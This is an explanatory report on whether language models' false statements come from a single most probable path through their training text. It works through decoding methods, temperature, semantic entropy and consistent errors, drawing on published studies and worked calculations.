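# Do language models' false statements follow a single most probable path through their training text?

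## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer most questions fluently, but some of what they write is false, such as a wrong date of birth, a court case that never took place, or a book that nobody wrote. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. One popular explanation is that the model followed the most probable path through the text it was trained on, and that this path ended in an error. This explanation combines several claims about probabilities and training text, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

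### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model is given the opening "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 44% as the next word, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To write a sentence, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position. After "all", the probability of "the" is 77%.

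The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. In the notation of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, this is

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". In the textbook example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. Such products shrink quickly. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a probability of only about 1% as a whole. An answer that a model gives nearly every time can therefore be improbable in any one wording, and a fair measure of its probability adds up all the wordings that mean the same thing.

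A separate rule turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding, the simplest strategy according to *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024), takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow "So long and thanks for" about one time in three. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 58%. At a temperature of zero, only the most probable token can be drawn, so sampling becomes greedy decoding.

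Training sets the probabilities, usually in stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If training goes well, the model's probabilities come close to how often that text continues in each possible way. A base model does not reliably behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers change this through post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and then usually on rewards for responses that people or automatic graders prefer. Each stage shifts the probabilities, so the finished assistant's most probable answer may not be the most common continuation in the original text.

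### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai and colleagues add that the model states them confidently. This usage excludes gibberish, which isn't plausible, and a short story that the user asked for, which the model doesn't present as fact. It also excludes "I don't know", which is an abstention.

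The definition leaves open what the statement has to be false about. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the answer has changed. Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then used it for any content that the source document did not support, even if the content was true. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word came to mean a false claim about the world.

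A statement can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which contradicts the passage but is correct about the world. Their other examples are more clear-cut. In one, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of expectations, but the model's summary states that it beat them. In another, a model with no document to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should specify which sources statements are checked against and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

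The popular explanation fits the Nobel question much better than the company summary. The article given to the model contained the correct revenue comparison, and the model could not have worked out how that particular company had done from frequencies in its training text. The Nobel answer had to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The proper test cases for the explanation are false statements about the world that a model makes when it has not been given a document.

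One explanation may not cover all of a model's false statements. OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford, warned in 2024 that the word "hallucination" had come to include almost every kind of error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the group saw no reason to expect the same mechanism to cause all of these errors.

### The single-route claim and its three parts

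In its strongest form, the explanation is that a false statement is the one most probable path through the training text. This report calls that the single-route claim. It seems to have no academic author and circulates in public discussion, usually to correct someone who has described a model as lying or imagining things. In the Hacker News thread *Why language models hallucinate*, posted by simianwords, one commenter denied that models hallucinate at all: "They just choose the most probabilistic next token." A softer version appears in teaching material. The University of Florida library guide *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* describes a language model's goal as predicting the most likely next word, and explains confident errors as answers that statistically fit a strong pattern.

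The fullest statement of the claim comes from a reader's comment on *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Another reader had said that a chatbot often gets a question right when asked a second time. The commenter replied that, when asked again, the model "eliminates the most probable path through its gradient of tokens" and takes the second most probable one. On this view, a model ranks its possible paths and drops the top one when the user complains.

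A third reader rightly objected that nothing in ordinary text generation rules out a path. When the user complains, the question, the wrong answer and the complaint all become part of the text from which the model computes its next probabilities. After a rejected answer, a different answer is a likely continuation. The second reply is therefore weak evidence of what ranked second for the original question. Finding that out requires asking the same question again in a new conversation.

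Alexander's own view is close to the single-route claim but differs in an important way, because he describes false statements as best guesses. A model that has to complete "I went out with my friend Mr." can do little better than "Smith", the most common surname, although the guess will usually be wrong. "Smith" is the most probable continuation but is still improbable. People who give the popular explanation tend to conflate the most probable continuation with a highly probable one.

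The closest idea in the research literature is the "imitative falsehood", which *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Lin and colleagues present imitation of the training text as one possible cause of false answers among others. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct product is 152,643), they attributed the error to a failure to learn multiplication well enough from the training text. Their definition also doesn't require an imitative falsehood to be the only likely answer.

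The single-route claim needs more than either of these accounts. It has three parts:

- the false answer has a high probability;
- it is the only likely answer;
- it comes from the training text.

Probability is the easiest of these to measure when the developer gives access to token probabilities, because multiplying them gives the probability of a particular wording. Without that access, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. In both cases, they should combine different wordings of the same answer and report the answer's probability as well as its rank.

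Whether an answer is the only likely one depends on how probable the other answers are. OATML tests this by asking the question again with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random draws, and checking whether the meaning of the answer changes. The test requires sampling at a temperature above zero. At zero, known as greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, whether it has 99% of the probability or barely more than the next most probable one.

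Read loosely, the part of the claim about training text cannot be false, because everything a model writes, true or false, depends on its training in some way. To be testable, the claim must mean that the false statement itself, or something close to it in meaning, appears in the training text. Researchers can test this by searching the text or by training a model on text whose contents are known. The claim can also be tested theoretically. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, base models will make some errors even if their training text contains none.

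### A stranger's birthday and a popular misconception

Two questions show that one part of the claim can be true when another is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". His birthday is in the autumn, so all three are wrong.

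If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday except that it is a date, its probability may spread over the whole calendar. If the spread is even, each of 365 dates gets about 0.27%. One Hacker News commenter concluded the opposite of the single-route claim: "The model head doesn't hallucinate. The sampler does." The "head" is the part of the network that outputs the probabilities. On this view, an even spread correctly represents the model's lack of information, and the falsehood arises only when the program has to pick a date. Real spreads are unlikely to be perfectly even, and if one date is slightly more probable than the others, greedy decoding will produce it every time. A user who saw only those identical answers could easily think the model had given that date a high probability, when it was well under 1%.

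Three attempts are a small sample, but they count against a strong form of the claim. If one date had held 90% of the probability and the draws were independent, three different answers would have come up less than 3% of the time. If the leading date had held only half of the probability, the chance could have been as high as 50%, so the three answers cannot rule out a moderate favourite. They also don't show where the dates came from. The theory shows that no false source is necessary, since a base model may invent a birthday that is missing from its training text.

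The single-route claim is most likely to be right about popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and its answer was that you may develop arthritis. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. People have written both things many times. In such cases, most of the probability may well sit on one false answer that has an obvious source in human writing.

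Even so, the models' answers alone are not enough to test the claim. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main test, which shows the most probable token at each step but not how much more probable it is than the alternatives. People have written a lot to correct the belief about knuckles, so the true answer may have a substantial share of the probability. Training text can leave a model with substantial probability on each of two answers. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog post about an Australian mountain with two published heights, found about 75% of the probability on the current figure and 24% on the outdated one.

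### Three meanings of "local optimum"

Talk of paths and gradients often brings in a further phrase, "local optimum". It means a point that no small change improves, and it is easy to misread because the thing being improved varies:

- **Training loss**, the penalty for poor predictions: Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work with Kalai, explains that a model at any local optimum of this loss is calibrated, in the limited sense that its theorem needs.
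- **Test scores:** when only correct answers earn points, a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none, as OpenAI points out, so a switch to abstention cannot raise the score.
- **Answer probability:** greedy decoding makes the best choice at each single step, a "local argmax" in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides, and can miss a text that is more probable as a whole.

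## Does a model write out its most probable answer?

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text after only two tokens. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 as the start of its answer and token B a probability of 0.4. After A, two continuations have 0.5 each. After B, one continuation has 0.9 and the other 0.1. Multiplying along each route gives four possible texts:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole text |
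| --- | --- | --- |
| A (0.6) | first continuation (0.5) | 0.30 |
| A (0.6) | second continuation (0.5) | 0.30 |
| B (0.4) | first continuation (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | second continuation (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks A as the first token, because A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and ends with a text of probability 0.30. The most probable text has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding can't reach it because it starts with B, the less probable token. The greedy text is a local optimum of answer probability only in the narrow sense that, at each step, no other token was more probable given the tokens already written.

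If the two texts starting with A are wordings of the same answer, as "July 3" and "July third" would be, that answer has a total probability of 0.60. The most probable single wording, at 0.36, belongs to a different and less probable answer. Greedy decoding misses that wording and so gives the more probable answer. Anyone who refers to "the most probable path" therefore has to specify whether they mean tokens, wordings or meanings.

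Greedy decoding does worse when the right answer can start with different tokens. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of its accepted names together had about 50% of the probability, including 24% for "Saint", 13% for "C" and 12% for "St". The token "Mos", which starts a competing answer, had 31%, so greedy decoding chose it.

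Such cases are probably uncommon. In nine post-trained models, Yeom and colleagues counted the wrong answers whose first token matched none of the right answer's names, even though those names together had at least 20% of the probability. These made up between 3% and 10% of all wrong answers. The count also includes cases where the wrong token was more probable than all the right names together. In the larger models, the right answer's probability was mostly on one wording, and the wrong token had a higher probability.

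### The most probable text is often a bad one

Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. In the example above, a beam of two would keep both A and B after the first step and find the text with probability 0.36 at the second. With longer texts, beam search can still drop a beginning that would have led to the most probable text. Checking every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more twenty-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

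Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify a translation model's most probable output. A text's probability falls with every added token, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as it was less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran this search on 2,169 sentences from an English–German test set. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7% with a beam of ten, and still missed it for 53.6% with a beam of 100.

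Missing the most probable translation usually helped, because for 51.8% of the sentences it was empty. An empty translation needs only the end marker, so even at a probability of 2% it is the most probable if the best full translation has 1%. Beam search scored 30.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and exact search scored 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work.

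A related problem occurs in open-ended writing, where searching for highly probable text can produce repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced a sentence about a study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs, so a loop reinforces itself. Sampling from the full range of tokens avoided the loop but produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros", because tens of thousands of tokens with tiny individual probabilities together come up often enough to make a text incoherent.

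Their remedy, nucleus sampling, is a compromise between the two. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and draws the next token from that set. The resulting text is less probable than beam search output and closer to human writing.

A model trained to imitate human text gives its highest probabilities to text that no human would write. Similarly, if a weighted coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nobody should expect to see it. The most probable text is a poor guide to what the training text is typically like, which is a problem for a theory that the most probable path runs through the training text.

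Both studies used models much smaller than today's, but loops still occur. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents. With very long inputs, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B kept writing until it hit the length limit in 14% of responses at a temperature of zero and 2% at a temperature of one.

### Does a lower temperature make answers truer?

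Temperature works on one token at a time. A temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results to add up to one. Lowering it doesn't always bring a program closer to the most probable text. In the two-token example, sampling produces the 0.36 text in 36% of attempts at a temperature of 1, in 30% at 0.5 and never at zero, because lowering the temperature makes A more likely to be drawn first (69% at 0.5).

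Whether greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling depends on whether the most probable answer is true. If the true answer has a probability of 60% and a false one 40%, greedy decoding always gives the true answer, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gives it 60% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, greedy decoding always gives the false answer, and sampling gives the true one 40% of the time. Across many questions, greedy decoding's gains and losses in accuracy partly cancel out.

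Recent tests mostly find that temperature has a small effect on overall accuracy. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models 1,094 questions about little-known facts for which reputable sources give two different answers, without providing any documents to consult. For four open models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed the share of responses that gave both documented answers by less than half a percentage point. The share that gave neither, or included a wrong answer, changed by at most 1.4 points, rising for one model and falling for three.

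Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, likewise found that temperature had almost no effect in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Average hallucination rates for the two models tested, GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5, changed by only 0.4 points between the lowest and highest temperatures. Roig's results with supplied documents were more mixed. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave fewer invented answers in 53% of them. Accuracy typically differed by around two points between the best and worst temperatures.

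*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) points the other way. It reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose in every model tested, and that some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. But it included only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Accuracy on such a set can hardly rise, and the set leaves out questions on which sampling might have replaced a false answer with a true one. The experiment is good evidence that random draws can replace correct answers with false ones, especially in small models, but it doesn't measure the net effect over all questions.

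The flat average error rates also don't show that the model gave the same answers at each temperature. Two runs can have the same error rate but get different questions wrong, and only sampling each question repeatedly can reveal this.

### Is the sampler to blame?

The Hacker News commenter who blamed the sampler for hallucinations has some academic support. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, write that temperature and the other sampling settings "govern the degree of hallucination". They argue from decision theory that, if the model's probabilities are good estimates, taking the most probable token gives the lowest chance of error at that step, and drawing at random raises it.

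That is correct, but the lowest possible chance of error can still be very high. For the unknown birthday, with 365 equally likely dates, greedy decoding, sampling and beam search are all wrong 99.7% of the time, as is always answering 9 March. The program can avoid the falsehood only by not giving a date, and it will write "I don't know" only if the model gives those words enough probability.

A short calculation separates the sampler's share of the errors from the model's. Suppose a model's probabilities p₁, p₂, … for the possible answers match the chances that each is right. Greedy decoding is then right with a probability equal to the largest of them. Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks each answer i with probability pᵢ, and that answer is right with probability pᵢ, so sampling is right with probability

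p₁² + p₂² + …,

which never exceeds the largest pᵢ. With two answers at 60% and 40%, greedy decoding is wrong 40% of the time and sampling 48%. The random draw accounts for only eight of those 48 points. With 365 equal dates it accounts for nothing. The objection has most force when the model is nearly certain: at 99% and 1%, sampling doubles the error rate, from 1% to about 2%.

Fingscheidt and colleagues' example doesn't support the wider claim either. They asked a small Llama model which river flows through Braunschweig, in Germany. The correct answer is the Oker. With loose sampling settings, the model's reply was the "Ocker", which doesn't exist. When they excluded every token with a probability below 6%, the reply was the Oste, and with a limit of 15% it was the Oder. These are single replies from one small model, but stricter sampling replaced a misspelling of the right river's name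 with the names of two wrong rivers.

### How an early false token shapes what follows

Whichever rule picks a token, all later tokens depend on it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that swapping one token for another probable one can redirect the rest of the text. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes hallucination as this kind of drift, in which sampling produces an improbable but coherent token, later tokens build on it, and the network has no strong tendency to return to the facts.

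The token that sends a text wrong need not be improbable, though. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) presents three school maths problems on which a small Llama model's text went wrong at a single token. The model used greedy decoding in all three, so an unlucky draw can't have caused the errors. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the answer right. In all three problems, the better token had ranked second or third before the change. These examples illustrate faulty reasoning and provide little evidence of how often facts go wrong in this way.

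The best-known experiment on the consequences is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, using greedy decoding. A third asked whether a number was prime, and the rest concerned US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the replies began with "Yes" or "No", although a model can't reliably work out such answers in the single step that produces the first token. The models then gave a justification. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and added that it equals 13 × 745, which is false.

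Zhang and colleagues then asked the models about their false justifications in new conversations. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers called this effect snowballing, in which the first error leads to further errors that the model would not otherwise make. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct answer to the decisive check was always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised them.

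Changing the prompt gave stronger evidence that the order of the text mattered. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", so that the reasoning came before the verdict, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made almost no difference. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so these error rates are of historical interest, but a model's answer still depends on the text before it.

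Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tried to measure this dependence inside a small Qwen model, using prompts that the model sometimes continued truthfully and sometimes falsely. Akarlar copied internal values from a false run into a true one at a single step, and at the most sensitive layer the output turned false in 87.5% of trials. Copying in the other direction made a false run true in at most 33.3% of trials. Akarlar concludes that it is easy to push the model into a falsehood and hard to get it out. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the model got these prompts right only about 10% of the time without any intervention, so a disturbed text was more likely to end up false anyway. Each figure comes from only 24 trials.

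In current assistants, errors can carry over from one reply to the next. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations in which models had to cite sources, and checked whether wrong references from the first turn appeared again. For research questions, the share that did ranged from 3.7% (16 of 433) for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2. Hallucination rates also rose in later turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

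Fan and colleagues attribute the recurring references to the models' conditioning on their own mistakes. That is plausible, but the same topic might have led the models to produce the same false reference even without the first reply in the context. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the follow-up question in a conversation with the false reference removed. Most of the false references did not recur, although the follow-up questions may not have called for them.

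A model can also contradict a false statement it has just made. The reply that named the Oder as Braunschweig's river continued, "however, the Oder River does not flow through Braunschweig."

Path dependence supports part of the single-route claim. Once a falsehood is in the text, further falsehoods can become highly probable, even ones the model would reject if asked about them separately. If a model has written that someone was born on 3 July, "Cancer" is close to certain as the person's star sign. But the date itself may have had a probability of only 0.27%. The probability of the whole false story, given the original question, is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

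These experiments don't support the rest of the claim. A different first token may have been nearly as probable, as with A and B, and would have led to a different answer. The path in these experiments also runs through text the model has just produced, and none of them traced the first false token back to anything in the training text.

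## Does the same false answer come back when the question is asked again?

If a false statement is the only likely answer, a model should give it nearly every time someone asks the question in a new conversation. The number of attempts limits what repeated asking can show.

An answer with probability p appears in all k independent attempts with probability pᵏ. An answer with a probability of 50% appears ten times out of ten in about one test in a thousand, so ten identical answers are good evidence that the answer's probability is higher than that. They are much less useful for distinguishing a probability of 90% from one of 99%, since the first produces ten identical answers in 35% of tests and the second in 90%.

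### Measuring how far the answers spread

Semantic entropy, which OATML described in *Nature* in 2024, is a single number computed from a model's repeated answers to the same question. A program runs the model on the question ten times at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed. It then groups answers that share a meaning, using a second language model to check whether one answer entails another (if the first is true, the other must be too).

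Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. In reply to a question about a birthday, "3 July" entails "some time in July" but not the other way round, so the program keeps them apart. Once it has the groups, it computes

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is one group's share of the answers and ln is the natural logarithm.

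Suppose ten answers about a novelist's birthplace split into five for Lyon, three for Lille and two for Nice. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the most that ten answers can reach.

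That ceiling matters for questions like the unknown birthday. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the entropy is 5.90 nats, but ten draws will usually all be different and give an estimate of 2.30. Ten answers are enough to show that no single answer dominates, but not how many answers the model could give.

The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong, and the birthplace answers score 1.03 wherever the novelist was born.

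This version only counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. When the developer supplies token probabilities, the program can weight each sampled wording by its probability instead. OATML found the two versions performed about equally well.

Grouping answers by meaning changes which ones are flagged as unreliable. When OATML asked Meta's Llama 2 70B which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to, the model answered the industrial sector every time, but in different words. Entropy computed over the wordings wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable, while semantic entropy didn't. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, the model gave answers that differed in meaning. In one, the protein regulated the cell's internal skeleton, in another the exchange of genetic material, and in a third the breakdown of fats. STARD10 actually carries fats around the cell. The grouping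 can be too strict. For the launch date of a television service, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups and so wrongly flagged the answer.

OATML tested the measure on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which answered five sets of questions without consulting any documents. It scored the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect answer from a model has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

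As a predictor of wrong answers, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. Wrong answers therefore tended to vary more in meaning than right ones. This is evidence against the single-route claim as a general account, because that claim predicts that false answers will be about as stable as true ones.

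The result doesn't show what share of errors varied. OATML's method targets what the group calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. OATML said the method can't catch a model that is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way. Those errors still count in the AUROC, which lowers the score. From the method's success, OATML inferred that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds at the time. That seems fair for those models and questions, but the researchers had withheld the supporting passages partly to induce such errors, and the models are now several generations old.

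Longer texts need to be split into separate claims before they can be checked this way. If a model writes someone's biography twice, one version may cover the family and the other the career, so the two can differ without disagreeing. For 21 short biographies by GPT-4, OATML had a program extract 150 claims, turn each into questions, and ask the model for three new answers to each question. The variation among those answers identified false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was true.

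### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this approach leaves out. They took each model's greedy answer to a question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and inconsistent if even one differed. Inconsistent errors therefore include cases where nearly all the answers agreed as well as cases where they all differed.

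The study tested nine models on science and general trivia questions. Five were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and four from the Llama 3 family, and they had between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

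The number of self-consistent errors could stay flat as models grow for at least two reasons. Models of every size may fail on the same questions. Or larger models may correct some of these errors but settle on one wrong answer to other questions, where a smaller model would have given several. The totals fit both explanations, and only tracking individual questions across model sizes would distinguish them.

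The low temperature also makes these errors look more fixed than they are. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 50% and ten rivals have 5% each. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leading answer's probability to 91%, so 15 samples will all match it in about 24% of tests. At a temperature of 1, they would all match it in about one test in 33,000. The effect is smaller but still large when there is a single strong rival. If the split is 75% to 25% at a temperature of 1, it becomes 90% to 10% at 0.5, and the chance of 15 matches rises from 1% to 21%.

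So the model may originally have given only half of its probability to an error that passes this test. Some of the self-consistent errors would probably have varied at a temperature of 1. Every model had the same setting, so it alone can't explain the difference between small and large models.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods detect the two classes of error. For each model, they combined correct answers with only self-consistent errors in one set and with only inconsistent errors in another set of the same size. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 with inconsistent errors and 0.46 with self-consistent ones. Its AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both kinds of question.

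Much of this drop follows from the definition. An error that kept the same meaning through 15 samples will have an entropy at or near zero in a new set of samples. Correct answers sometimes vary, so on average they look less reliable than these errors, and the score can fall below 0.5.

The other detection methods are more informative, because they don't depend on the answers varying. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors as well. For the same Llama model and questions:

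| Detection method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The classifier is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples which patterns of internal values accompany wrong answers. Its score of 0.79 means that the model's internal values often differed between a fixed error and a correct answer, even though repeated sampling revealed no difference.

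Tan and colleagues improved on this by running the question and answer through another model and training a second classifier on that model's internal values. Combining the two classifiers raised the score for the Llama model from 0.79 to 0.87. They tried this because different models seldom made the same self-consistent errors. Larger helper models seem to work better, perhaps because they can often answer the question correctly themselves. When the team tested different helpers on the answers of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the two largest, with 70 and 72 billion, worked best. The best mixture gave 85% of the weight to the larger Llama model's signal in one case, and all of it to the larger Qwen model's in the other.

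### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning before answering could stop a model from giving the same false answer every time, since each run is another chance to correct the mistake, or it could lead every run to the same error. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one won't show which effect reasoning has, because the two usually differ in training as well.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided that problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi used two sizes, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, and sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from five benchmarks, three of competition mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Half of the study's 74,944 samples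 come from the two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off, and the rest come from four other models.

Althoubi measured repetition with a collision index, the probability that two different wrong answers drawn at random from one model's attempts at a problem agree. Here "different" means two separate attempts. If a problem has n wrong answers, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the index is

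C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

with the sum running over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose six of the eight attempts are wrong, and that four of them give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. The index is (4 × 3 + 0 + 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. Counting pairs gives the same result, since six answers form 15 pairs and six of those pairs match. The index is 1 if all the wrong answers agree and 0 if no two do. Althoubi averaged it over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

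Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons, five benchmarks at each of two sizes. The median rise was 0.13. These are the results for the larger model on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems with two or more wrong answers, reasoning off | The same, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 103 | 26 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
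| AIME (harder mathematics) | 77 | 28 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 120 | 83 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, ten options) | 75 | 48 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The remaining benchmark, AMC, had both the smallest rise (from 0.218 to 0.253 in the smaller model) and the largest (from 0.163 to 0.594 in the larger one). It has only 83 problems, so neither rise is strong evidence.

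If the switch had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because two models produced all of them, and Althoubi bases the argument on the consistency of the pattern rather than on this probability. The individual results are less certain, since four of the ten have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

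A more serious worry is that the problems the model still got wrong with reasoning on, which the table shows were far fewer, may have been the ones with an especially tempting mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that had at least two wrong answers in both modes. One comparison had too few problems left, but in the other nine the index rose again, by a median of 0.12. On MATH-500 with the larger model, it rose from 0.297 to 0.453, but this comparison used only 19 problems, and the interval for the increase runs from −0.02 to +0.31.

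Reasoning seems to bring wrong answers closer to what a single most probable path would produce, but on open-ended problems they still often differ. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem disagreed about half the time on MATH-500 and about four times in five on AIME. The multiple-choice figures are higher partly because there are fewer possible wrong answers. A model that picked evenly among the three wrong options of a four-option question would have an index of 0.33.

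With reasoning on, a user would also see fewer repeated false answers in total, because the drop in errors outweighed the higher chance that each remaining false answer comes back. Multiplying the number of problems by the collision index gives the expected number of problems on which two randomly drawn wrong answers would match. Turning reasoning on lowers that number from about 31 to 13 on MATH-500, from 7 to 5 on AIME, from 73 to 62 on GPQA-Diamond, and from 44 to 37 on MMLU-Pro.

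Althoubi describes a similar trade-off for majority voting, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. Voting fails when the wrong answers agree, so reasoning should make it less useful. But reasoning also reduced the average share of hard problems, those with three or fewer correct answers out of eight, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

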